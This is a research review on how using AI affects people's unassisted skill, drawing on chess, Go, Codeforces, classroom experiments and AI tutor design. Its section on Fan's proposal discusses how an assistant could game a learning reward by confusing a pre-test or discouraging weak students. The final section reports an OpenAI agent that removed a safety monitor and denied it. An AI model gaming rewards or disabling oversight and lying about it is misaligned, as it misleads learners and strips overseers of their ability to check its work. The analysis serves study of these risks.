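Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to a chatbot helped students learn. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as blockchain or gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group averaged 56.3%. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations), or one extra correct answer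 for every three students. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The students allowed to use AI also cheated more on the first test, which could explain up to a third of the initial gain, but not their lead a week later.

The results probably differ mainly because the AI replaced different work. In the fractions experiments, it did the same work that the final problems tested. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and mechanisms, while the AI mostly explained concepts or drafted text. Students who could use it spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The topics were also new to them, so an explanation could teach them something, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants already knew how to work with fractions and mainly needed practice.

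The Middlebury students also had better reasons to learn. They knew that tests were coming, each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, and they couldn't leave early by finishing fast. With homework, a student can stop as soon as it is done. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a working paper by David Strömberg and two colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months. According to Contractor and Reyes, the exam-score losses were concentrated among pupils whose unusually quick, high-scoring homework suggested that an AI had done it.

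A week is also a short delay, and *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) used a longer one. It gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied AI concepts either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. Fan reports that the ChatGPT group, about 60 of the 120 students, scored 11 percentage points lower.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students who mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things with students who mainly had it write for them. The students who had it write produced much better essays with AI, by 0.54 standard deviations, but a week later, without it, their essays were no better than the control group's. On the knowledge test that week, they scored 0.19 standard deviations above the control group, and the students who asked for explanations scored 0.29 above. Neither lead was clearly distinguishable from chance, and the difference between them is small. The gains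 that disappeared were therefore mainly in writing, which these students had left to ChatGPT.

### Is the person's own thinking the reason?

Fan ranks this evidence by what the researchers controlled. The top tier contains the trials by Bastani, Kumar and Alsaiari and their colleagues, which randomised the form of help. The second tier contains trials in which researchers randomised access to AI and then observed how people used it, such as those by Liu and colleagues, by Contractor and Reyes, and by Shen and Tamkin, who studied programmers. Records of everyday use come last because they rarely show what anyone learned. Fan leaves out the chess experiment, which belongs in the top tier.

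The mathematics and chess experiments show that the form of help can change what people can later do alone. Most of the researchers think this is because people learn by working through a problem, and an answer on demand lets them skip that work. But no trial in Fan's review randomised the thinking itself, so Fan calls this explanation a "strong, consistent, but not yet established candidate". Other effects of the help could explain part of the results. The chess button also reduced the number of games people played and their sense of accomplishment, and a coach gives people new information as well as something to think about.

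Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to measure people's thinking directly. They had 124 adults solve puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone began and ended without AI. In the 20 minutes between, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal an object's position. A solved puzzle earned 1 point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The larger deduction should make people rely more on themselves.

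The groups improved in the order this would predict. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. But even the largest difference, between no help and cheap help, was significant only by a lenient standard, and all three groups were about equally accurate at the end. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did, which would make any effect of the price harder to detect.

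Wu and colleagues then estimated how each person's ability had changed:

δ = α₀ + α₁θ + α₂S + error,

where δ is the change, θ is her initial ability, and S is the share of her time on each puzzle that she spent working before she first asked for help. Their estimate of α₂ was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions at the end. The number of requests, by contrast, predicted nothing. This makes sense if thinking is what matters, because someone who works on a puzzle for three minutes before asking has done more of it than someone who asks at once. But people decided for themselves how long to think, and those who held out longer may have been the kind of people who learn faster anyway.

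Fan suggests keeping the AI the same and varying how people are told to use it. For example, everyone could receive the same answers, but a randomly chosen half would first have to write down their own attempt. If that half later did better without the AI, the most likely reason would be the effort they made before seeing the answer, since both halves got the same information. The experiment should include experts as well as novices, because experts, like the senior patent lawyers, may get useful practice even when they read the answer first.

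## Which conditions separate improvement from decline?

No single condition predicts the result in every case so far. Seven conditions are plausible, and each gives a reason why people who work with AI might improve their skills or at least keep them.

- People must still perform without the AI, as tournament players do.
- They attempt the task before they see the answer, so they still get the practice.
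- Feedback is fast and reliable, so they can connect a mistake with its correction.
- They already have expertise, so they can tell good output from bad.
- Unassisted skill still brings prizes, pay or status. A doctor may have to work without AI on some days and yet earn nothing extra for doing it well.
- They can study the AI's output, for example by asking what it would do in a slightly different position.
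- The AI offers ideas that are new to the field, and not only quicker answers.

The table compares the main cases. Many of its entries are rough judgements, and the last column describes performance without AI.

| Case | Must perform alone | Tries first | Fast, reliable feedback | Already expert | Skill brings rewards | Can study output | New ideas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
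| Go professionals with AlphaGo's games only, 2016–17 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little change |
| Go professionals with open engines | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better openings |
| Chess players with early home computers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Slightly better |
| Chess club players, answer only after moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 64% better |
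| Chess club players, answer on demand | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 30% better |
| Casual chess players on Lichess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No clear effect |
| Polish endoscopists | Some days | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Worse, but disputed |
| Japanese endoscopists with high initial rates | Some days | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Better |
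| Customer-support agents | In outages | No | Partly | Mixed | No | Yes | No | Faster |
| Senior patent lawyers | No | Varied | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Better |
| Junior patent lawyers | No | Varied | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No average gain |
| Turkish pupils with an ordinary chatbot | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Worse |
| Turkish pupils with a hint-giving tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No clear change |
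| Middlebury students with a chatbot | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Better |

### Where the conditions fail to predict the result

People can gain skill even when they seldom have to perform alone. Customer-support agents improved although nobody banned their assistant and they rarely had to work without it. Senior patent lawyers also improved without a ban. Having to perform alone doesn't guarantee a gain, either. The chess club players knew they would face human opponents without help, yet they pressed the answer button more and more.

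Trying first has the best experimental support, because the button was the only difference between the groups in the chess club experiment. But both groups trained with AI, so the experiment can't show that either learned more than it would have without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that earlier research had shown withholding answers could prevent losses, but not that it could produce gains over having no AI. The Turkish pupils with the hint-giving tutor are an example. Trying first may protect the practice people would have had anyway, while further improvement has to come from something the AI adds, such as a correction, an explanation or a practice partner.

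Feedback helps explain why Go professionals improved only once they could use programs to evaluate their own moves. Yet players on Lichess had equally fast and accurate feedback, and Riedl and Bogert found no average effect on their later play. Only 29% of players requested an analysis of at least one of their first 50 games. Riedl and Bogert suggest that once feedback is freely available, improvement depends on how hard people work with it, but they did not measure this.

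An AI can also be so reliable that people stop paying attention. Yao cites a field experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. A reliable AI may therefore help people when it gives feedback on their own attempts, but harm them when it gives answers before they try.

The patent experiment is the main evidence that expertise helps. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes David Autor's view that only practitioners with "foundational mental models" had improved their underlying skills. But the experiment enrolled 133 lawyers, a third of them without the tool, so the comparison between senior and junior lawyers involves small groups. INSEAD Knowledge also reports that greater skill did not protect the chess club players from the harm of using the answer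 button.

Whether expertise helps people learn from AI probably depends on what there is to learn. The support assistant passed on the best agents' methods, which a newcomer could adopt without much judgement. But a lawyer who can see a subtle flaw in a patent draft learns more from the draft than one who can't.

The effect of rewards is harder to isolate because rewards usually come with a test taken without AI. Middlebury students, who earned lottery tickets for correct answers, learned more with a chatbot, while people who did fraction problems for a flat fee performed worse after using one. But the tasks were so different that payment may have had little to do with the difference in results.

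People who can study an AI's output may not do so. Programmers learning the Trio library with AI could read every line of the code the AI wrote, but they scored lower on the quiz than those who learned without it. By contrast, three doctors who trained with an AI that only drew boxes around growths later found more growths on their own than three who had trained without AI.

For most people to improve, the AI only has to offer ideas that are new to them, even if they aren't new to the field. Home chess computers in the 1980s had less chess knowledge than a good teacher but still raised players' ratings. Ideas new to the field should matter most to its best people, who have few or no human teachers with better ideas than their own.

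The Polish and Japanese endoscopists have identical entries in the table but opposite results. The table may omit an important condition, such as how closely the doctors watched the screen, or AI may not have caused the Polish decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence that people lose skill as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. Most of the other poor results come from learners who gained less than they could have. The evidence therefore better supports the conditions as explanations of how people learn than of how experts lose skill they already have.

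### What Go and chess can't separate

Today's Go and chess professionals all share five of the conditions: they must compete without engines, winning brings them money and status, they are already experts, they get fast and reliable feedback, and they can explore any position they like. Some of these conditions have the same source. Tournaments both ban engines and reward good play, and an engine that grades a move can also show what would have happened after a different one. Because professionals share all five, comparing them with each other can't show which conditions matter.

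Between AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in 2017, Go professionals had expertise, rewards, tournaments without AI and some startling new ideas, but they hardly improved. Those four conditions were evidently not enough, at least over 19 months. The open engines then brought feedback, a way to explore and many more new ideas all at once, so we can't tell from the timing which of these mattered.

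Correspondence chess rewards results, as tournament chess does, but allows engines. If correspondence players' unassisted skill declined after they came to rely on engines, while tournament players of similar strength kept theirs, that would suggest that the tournament ban on engines helps preserve skill. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it could be misleading because people who prefer correspondence chess may already differ from tournament players.

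The ban on engines also can't explain an improvement by itself, since chess and Go players had to think for themselves long before strong programs existed. The ban could only affect how players use AI once they have it. To test whether it does, researchers need to compare people who use the same AI tools, only some of whom face a contest without AI.

### Competitive programmers with and without AI-free contests

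The best test of this kind is the November 2026 version of Yao's study. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody supervises the users, and the site can't enforce the rule against AI that it introduced for contests in September 2024. Codeforces gives each user a rating similar to an Elo rating in chess.

Of these users, 2,480 had also appeared on the rosters of two contests where AI is unavailable. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for individuals selected through national competitions. Supervisors watch the contestants at the finals, which normally take place in person, and the contestants have no outside help. The qualifying rounds also prohibit AI.

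Yao had no record of who used AI, so inferred it from how people practised. Someone working alone often has to correct and resubmit a failed program, while someone who gets the program from an AI may succeed at once. Yao therefore looked for people who solved more problems on the first attempt, needed fewer attempts for each solved problem and made fewer new attempts within 30 minutes of a failure, and used a statistical method to combine these three measures into one score.

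The study compares users who entered their first rated contest before 2019 with users who entered theirs after June 2021, when GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, came out. After ChatGPT's release, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more among the newer users, and their typical number of attempts fell by 0.33 more (both p < 0.001).

Yao then took 6,690 users who stayed active and compared each user's average rating before and after ChatGPT's release. The table shows how much more or less a user's rating rose for each additional unit of the score, among users who started with the same rating.

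| First rated contest | Not on the rosters | On the rosters | Difference | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | −12.2 | −2.4 | −9.8 | 0.048 |
| 2015–2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 | −1.2 | 0.86 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 | −10.5 | 0.079 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 | −36.9 | 0.044 |

Among users not on the rosters, stronger signs of AI use were associated with modestly slower rating growth (p < 0.0001). The average gain was 300 rating points, and a user one standard deviation higher on the AI-use score gained about 18 fewer. For users on the rosters, the association was too weak to distinguish from zero (p = 0.58).

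The last analysis covers 444 people who competed in the ICPC between 2023 and 2025. Yao measured how far each person's practice had moved towards the AI pattern. Among those who started after Copilot's release, a shift of one unit was associated with their team solving 0.142 more problems (p = 0.055). This association was 0.190 problems per unit stronger than among those who started before 2019 (p = 0.028). By the 0.190 estimate, a shift one standard deviation larger would mean about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

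This positive result is fragile because it rests on 67 recent entrants, who share their scores with two teammates. A more conservative estimate of the uncertainty raises the p-value for the difference from 0.028 to 0.18. When Yao included people who had practised less, the difference shrank to between 0.084 and 0.148 problems and was no longer statistically significant. The IOI result is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

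### Did the ban change how people practised?

Yao explains the pattern with a simple model in which a person's unassisted skill z depends on her effort e and her use of AI a:

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0.

Someone who makes no effort learns nothing, however much she uses AI. Yao also assumes that AI makes effort more productive, so a person who does the work learns more if she uses AI as well. She will make the effort if

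V × Pr(z ≥ z̄) − κ > 0,

where V is the value of a place in the contest, z̄ is the skill needed to qualify and κ is the cost of the effort. Suppose a place is worth 1,000 hours of work to her and the necessary practice takes 200. With a 30% chance of qualifying, the effort is worth 300 hours and she should practise. With a 10% chance it is worth only 100, so she might as well let the AI do the exercises. Even if a ban on AI does motivate people, it may do little for those who have almost no chance of succeeding.

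But the ban could produce the same pattern by selecting people who learned well, without motivating anyone to practise differently. Suppose 100 programmers all show strong signs of AI use. Fifty study the AI's solutions and improve, while the other fifty just submit them. If only those who studied pass the qualifying rounds, AI use will be associated with slow progress among those who fail to qualify, but not among those who qualify.

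Yao acknowledges that the data fit both explanations, and bases the policy argument on selection alone. The study is therefore better evidence that a test without AI can identify people who have learned than that expecting such a test makes them learn. People on the rosters also often had coaches, teammates and carefully chosen problems, which could have helped them whether or not they faced a ban.

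Even the selection explanation holds only if the score measures AI use, and that is doubtful. People who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before Copilot or ChatGPT, solved problems on the first attempt just as often as later entrants at the same stage of their careers. There was no sudden change when ChatGPT appeared. The gap between the newest and oldest groups was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have been less useful, and absent on the easiest ones. A gradual change in how people practise could explain all of this.

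The difference between users on and off the rosters also depends on who is in the sample. When Yao included users with very little recent practice, the association with slower rating growth became significant among those on the rosters as well (p = 0.040). People may also use AI in Codeforces contests, so the ratings aren't a pure measure of unassisted skill.

Another of Yao's checks weakens the case that AI use slowed anyone's learning. Among users not on the rosters, those whose practice moved further towards the AI pattern did not gain significantly fewer rating points (p = 0.38). Yao replies that the effects may have cancelled out, with some people learning more and others less. That is possible, but then the slower growth in the table may mostly reflect what kind of person has a high score.

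A stronger test would give similar learners the same AI and tell a random half, at the start, that they will face an important exam without it. If that half practised differently and then did better on an exam that everyone took, the likely cause would be that they expected to have to perform alone.

### What if an employer only wants the output?

Games may be a poor guide to other work because spectators pay to watch people play. This gives organisers a commercial reason to ban engines, and players a reason to stay strong without them. A software company usually cares only whether its software works. If an AI writes it better, asking employees to write it themselves would cost money and might make the product worse.

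Human involvement can reduce quality as well as speed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. In advanced chess, too, human-engine teams came to play worse than the engine alone as engines improved. Yao mentions a study of taxi drivers in which AI route suggestions made less skilled drivers more productive without making them more skilled.

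The programming study doesn't resolve this objection, because the ICPC and the IOI are also games in the sense that nobody needs the programs contestants write. Employers and universities value the results as a sign of ability, but that gives people a reason to maintain unassisted skill only as long as employers still want that skill.

The usual answer is that people must be able to catch the AI's errors and do the work where it fails. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as hard. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those who didn't. Today's models are much stronger, so the particular task matters less than the fact that the consultants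 often failed to notice when they shouldn't rely on the AI.

Improving the AI may not solve this problem, because a more reliable system gives people less practice at the work they must take over when it fails. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10 cases out of 100 and a skilled checker catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. A better model makes only 4 errors, but the checker has lost practice and now catches 40%, so about 2.4 get through. If she still caught 60%, only 1.6 would. The rate of uncaught errors is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the checker misses, so a large enough rise in that share outweighs the improvement in the AI.

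Such losses can go unnoticed as long as the system works. Yao mentions an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for. An employer who looks only at finished accounts might not discover this until the software makes a serious mistake.

This reply justifies keeping unassisted skill only where people can still improve the AI's work. In chess, for example, nobody employs grandmasters to correct Stockfish. Checking may also require different skills from doing the work, and a company may need only a few people who can check. But those people need regular practice, and an employer that pays for it may lose them to a competitor. Companies could therefore invest too little in unassisted skill, even where everyone would benefit from more of it.

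## How could an AI system be built to leave its users more capable?

The quickest way for developers to make an assistant leave more of the work to its users is to instruct the model to hint before it answers. They can also change the interface so that people must make an attempt or wait before help appears. The most ambitious approach is to train the model on how well people later do without it. Such instructions and interfaces already exist, but nobody seems to have trained a widely used assistant on its users' later performance, which is slow and expensive to measure.

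### Learning modes in commercial assistants

ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, relies on instructions to the model that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other education experts (*Introducing study mode*, 2025). A student who asks for help with an equation should get a guiding question or a hint, and perhaps a quiz later, instead of the solution. OpenAI warned that using instructions alone would lead to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Students can switch the mode off mid-conversation.

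OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some used one of two versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes, and the rest used Google Search and YouTube with the AI summaries turned off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher (for example, 69 points instead of 60). In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

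The study had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the hints caused the gain. At Middlebury, students also learned more about unfamiliar subjects with a chatbot that gave direct answers. OpenAI was testing its own product and had not finished the analysis. Even so, evidence of this kind is rare. Fan found no public evaluation of what people learn from any commercial learning mode.

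People also have to choose to use study mode. Leah Belsky of OpenAI said it would take "a committed student" to use it, according to Dataconomy. Blockchain.News' *ChatGPT Study Mode removal sparks learning risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, noticed that study mode had disappeared from ChatGPT's menus. OpenAI told him that it still worked if users typed a command, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts*, which adds that Claude and Gemini still displayed their own study modes. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use these modes or keep using them. The removal from the menus suggests that study mode was not popular, but OpenAI might just have been tidying them.

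### Deciding when to step in

An interface can require users to attempt a problem before they see the AI's answer, whereas instructions can only encourage them to. The chess club players who learned most had a platform that showed the best move only after they had chosen their own. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see or accept an AI's advice. This reduced their overreliance on the AI, though that is different from improving their later skill.

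A fixed rule has drawbacks, however. If the interface demands an attempt, a student in a hurry can type anything. A five-minute wait may let a student who is one step from the solution get there alone, but it wastes the time of a beginner who doesn't understand the question. A good tutor watches the student work and decides when to help based on what she sees.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make this decision. One model played a student and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Another model, the teacher, saw this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send a message, with a limit of one message per problem. The student then continued from that point. Because the student had already finished every problem alone, the researchers knew when it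 would have succeeded without help.

The four teacher models stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of only 18% of the student's reasoning. The student could solve 43% of the problems alone, but GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of those too. Telling the models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference. Twenty-five people also played the teacher on brain teasers from a set of 30, and they held back more than the models did on that set.

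| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning seen before stepping in | 74% | 24% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that came close to revealing it | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| Messages that only ruled out a wrong path | 7.2% | 0% |

The models did better when they could read the student's whole attempt, and see whether the answer was right, before choosing where to step in. With this information, they helped on 54% of problems and interrupted fewer than 3% of the successful attempts. Their help also raised the student's accuracy by 30 percentage points on the problems where they stepped in, compared with 20 points without it. Part of the problem, then, is that the models can't tell early on whether a student will succeed. A real tutor can't know this in advance either, but she can make a reasonable guess if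 she knows her student.

It is still unknown whether better-timed help improves transfer. Teo and colleagues gave the student model new problems that required the same skills, but only after the ordinary, badly timed help. The student's accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, none of them clearly different from zero. These results are weak evidence about people, because the student model did not practise or remember anything between problems. It received the earlier problem and the teacher's message as part of its input.

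### What people said to the assistant

Li and colleagues studied how real people talked to an assistant that would give answers on request. In their main experiment, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello, in which players compete to have the most discs on a board of 64 squares. They could chat with GPT-5.5, which had access to the best next move. Then they played two similar positions alone. Another 100 people played all three positions without AI.

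People with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the two later games, the groups were only 0.25 discs apart, which could easily be chance. But people who had more often explained their thinking to the assistant did better alone (a correlation of +0.36), and those who had more often asked it for the next move did worse (−0.22). During the assisted game, asking for moves had gone with better results (+0.38), while explaining their thinking had made no difference.

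People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages later finished with 1.8 more discs than people who had never had AI. Some of them may have learned from the assistant, or people who explain themselves may also concentrate harder. Thinking aloud was unrelated to people's self-rated skill and to how well they played their first move, before they could use the assistant. But these were crude measures of skill, and the researchers did not assign anyone to think aloud.

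The researchers tested experimentally how the wording of a message affects the model's reply, by rewriting participants' messages and sending them to the model again. The model more often just gave a move when the message was rewritten as a direct request for one, and more often described the position when it was rewritten as a question about the previous move. An assistant could therefore prompt people to say what they are considering, which would also reveal their misunderstandings. One player overlooked that discs can be captured diagonally, and the assistant could correct her only because she had said she thought a corner was safe.

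### Chess programs that suit a weaker partner

Chess researchers have gone further and built programs whose objective takes account of a weaker player. Strong engines often recommend moves that work only if the player finds several difficult moves afterwards. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build a program that leaves positions a weaker partner could take over at any moment. The researchers used a form of team chess in which a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. The weak partner was a version of Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, in this case players stronger than only about 20% of those on Lichess.

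One of their programs looks two moves ahead and considers the four equally likely combinations of who will play them. It chooses the move m that maximises

¼ Σₛ w(m, s),

where s is one of the four combinations and w is the team's chance of winning. Suppose, to simplify, that only the partner's next turn matters. A brilliant sacrifice gives a 90% chance of winning if the strong program plays that turn, but 40% if Maia does, for an average of 65%. A quieter move that gives 75% and 70% averages 72.5%, so the program plays the quieter move.

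Paired with Maia, this program scored 66.5% against a team of Maia and Leela, a much stronger engine modelled on AlphaZero. In ordinary chess against Leela, it scored only 14%. Its own moves lost 1.37 percentage points of winning chances each, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its partner's moves lost 3.37, much less than the opposing Maia's 4.21. Some of that difference came from the program setting traps for the opposing Maia rather than helping its own.

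A more recent study tested the idea on people. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict how players of each rating would continue and how their games would end. From the possible moves a in position s, their assistant recommends the one with the largest

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

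where V is the result the player can expect if she chooses for herself, and Q is the result she can expect if she plays a and then continues in her usual way. If the assistant can intervene only once, it should wait for the position where Δ is greatest. In 600 games by 20 players, this advice significantly improved the results of weak and average players, and helped strong players about as much as Stockfish's advice did.

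Neither study measured learning. Maia could not learn during the games, and Narayanan and colleagues measured only assisted play. The objective could work against learning, because it accommodates a player's weaknesses instead of correcting them. If a player is bad at endgames, the assistant will steer her away from them, and she will get less practice.

A program meant to teach would need nearly the opposite objective. It would look for positions that she can't yet handle but could with practice. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) similarly proposes an AI that adjusts its level to be neither too hard nor too easy for its user. The chess methods could help, since they predict what a player will find difficult. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 2025 system, Maia4All, that can model an individual player from a small number of games.

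### Why later skill is hard to train on

Developers usually train assistants on signals that arrive quickly, such as whether a person preferred one reply to another or whether a program passed its tests. What a user learned may show only weeks later, and only if someone tests for it. By then a student may have had two hundred conversations with the assistant, and one exam result can't show which ones helped.

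The effects are also likely to be small. Fan suggests planning for differences of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 1,570 people for each version of the assistant, and more if they are grouped in classes. A developer could need a whole term and more than 3,000 students to learn which of two versions teaches better.

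How well people perform with an assistant, and how satisfied they are with it, can be misleading measures of how much they learn. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who did better with the assistant tended to do worse afterwards (a correlation of −0.31). One participant sent five messages, "Where?!" and then "now?" four times, and won the assisted game with 33 discs but then averaged only 24 alone. This person strongly agreed that the assistant had done what they wanted. Another participant, who never asked for a move, lost the assisted game with 19 discs but then averaged 36 alone, tied for the best result in the study, and called the assistant "not helpful". The researchers chose these two as extreme cases, but their ratings show how training an assistant on user satisfaction could reward it for teaching people less.

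Simulated students would give faster results, since a developer could test one on a new problem within seconds. But an assistant trained on them might learn to suit the simulation rather than people. Hamade and colleagues saw something like this in chess. Programs designed to partner with Maia lost when paired instead with a weakened version of Stockfish that played at the same level but in a different style.

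OpenAI is trying to use students' chats to measure learning. Its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite uses models to find moments of learning in the chats, grade those moments, and track signs such as persistence over time. It can also include exam scores where schools provide them. OpenAI wants to use the results to improve its models and inform schools.

### Fan's proposal, and how an assistant could game it

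Fan wants to link conversations to tests that don't involve the assistant. Students who agreed to take part would use an ordinary assistant for their coursework, and researchers would classify each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, writing and checking. The students would take tests on the same topics without AI before and after the period of use. Later tests would measure what they retained and how well they solved unfamiliar problems. The records alone can't show what caused a difference, so in a separate experiment researchers would randomly assign people to get answers, hints, feedback on an attempt or only an evaluation of it.

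Such records could easily be used to monitor students. Fan therefore wants researchers to control the data rather than the teachers who give grades, and would forbid using it for important decisions about individuals. Students could opt out without academic penalty. The classification also needs checking, because when Fan classified work tasks by their leading verbs, the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other.

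Fan proposes this as a way of measuring learning. If a developer also used it as a training reward, the assistant could find ways to raise the score without teaching more. For example, if the reward is the gain between two tests, an assistant that could influence the first test might make it confusing. A student who should have scored 50 might then score 40, and her final score of 60 would count as a gain of 20 instead of 10. The assistant might also drill students on the exact type of question in the final test, or discourage weak students from taking that test.

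Rewards based on conversations are even easier to game. If the score rises when students think aloud, the assistant can raise it by getting them to say more, even if they don't think any more. Li and colleagues found that "thinking aloud" covers very different behaviour. When people named a move and asked whether it was any good, the odds that the assistant would reply with the best move were 6.7 times as high as after other think-aloud messages. Independent tests would expose an assistant that only looked educational, as long as the developer never trained on them.

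### Are instructions enough?

Liu and colleagues argue that "surface-level interventions" cannot make AI systems support people's long-term abilities. They expect assistants that ask questions instead of answering to be "band-aids", because users will still be tempted to hand over the work. Yet in the Turkish experiment, instructing the assistant to give hints was enough to remove any detectable loss on the exam. Liu and colleagues also call it an open question whether such an assistant could avoid the harm they found.

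The disagreement is partly about who chooses the tool. The researchers assigned the hint-giving tutor to the Turkish pupils, whereas ChatGPT users can leave study mode whenever its questions annoy them. Training the same behaviour into the model would make it more consistent, but users could still switch to a different assistant. Liu and colleagues' objection therefore also applies to deeper technical changes, unless most assistants adopt them or someone else decides which assistant people use.

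The Turkish tutor's instructions also included each problem's solution and guidance from teachers. Study mode has to handle any question without such preparation. Teo and colleagues' models still stepped in too often when told to do so only if necessary. Well-prepared instructions may be enough for a school with a fixed curriculum, but a general assistant probably needs training as well to judge how much help each person needs.

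Estonia is trying this approach nationally. Its upper secondary schools are piloting a version of ChatGPT that asks students questions (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026, *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia per integrar la IA*). OpenAI is also testing its measurement suite there, with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. But choosing an assistant for schools doesn't guarantee that students will use it. A participant in the national programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools for *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, and found huge differences between the schools, with people at some not even knowing how to create an account.

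## Should alignment research aim at these conditions?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their users and society want, including over the long run. Whether it should also try to keep people skilled depends on what researchers would do. They could measure how an assistant affects its users' abilities, offer people a version that teaches, or make teaching the default or even a goal of training. There is a good case for measuring, because developers hold most of the records and the results wouldn't commit anyone to a particular remedy. The case for changing everyone's assistant is weaker, partly because much of what helped Go and chess players came from contest rules and the players' own ambition.

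### Wanting the answer and wanting to improve

Liu and colleagues compare an AI assistant with a mentor whose student is learning to code. If the student keeps asking for help with problems, a good mentor eventually notices that he is only learning to rely on her, and talks to him about practising. Today's assistants almost never refuse to help except for safety reasons, so Liu and colleagues call them "short-term collaborators" and want developers to also optimise for people's long-term ability.

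On this view, an assistant that pleases a user today but leaves her less capable next year is misaligned, because it puts her short-term wishes ahead of her long-term interests. The chess club players, for example, pressed the answer button more and more, though many said they would rather train without it in future. A developer who trained the platform on their clicks would have moved it away from what they said they wanted.

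Many people who ask an assistant for help aren't trying to learn. A tenant who pastes in a letter from her landlord, in a language she can't read, just wants to know what it says. Even experts can sensibly give up a skill. A biologist who used to do her own statistics may prefer to spend that time in the laboratory, and she should be the one to decide which skills to keep.

But she can only decide well if she knows what she is giving up. She may expect to still be able to spot a flawed analysis in a colleague's paper, and find two years later that she can't. The Turkish pupils who used an ordinary chatbot made a similar mistake when they thought they had learned as much as their classmates. This is a good reason to tell people about the effects of using AI, but not to decide for them. An assistant that always tried to maximise its users' unassisted skill would also be misaligned, because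 it would give the tenant a grammar lesson.

### Experts who can check the machine

People who judge and correct AI systems need to know enough to recognise a mistake. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An engineer reviewing that agent's work must know the software well enough to notice that the monitor is missing. When Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on a library they had just learned, those who had learned it with AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors. If that result also holds for experienced reviewers, companies could lose the ability to check AI just as they hand more work to it.

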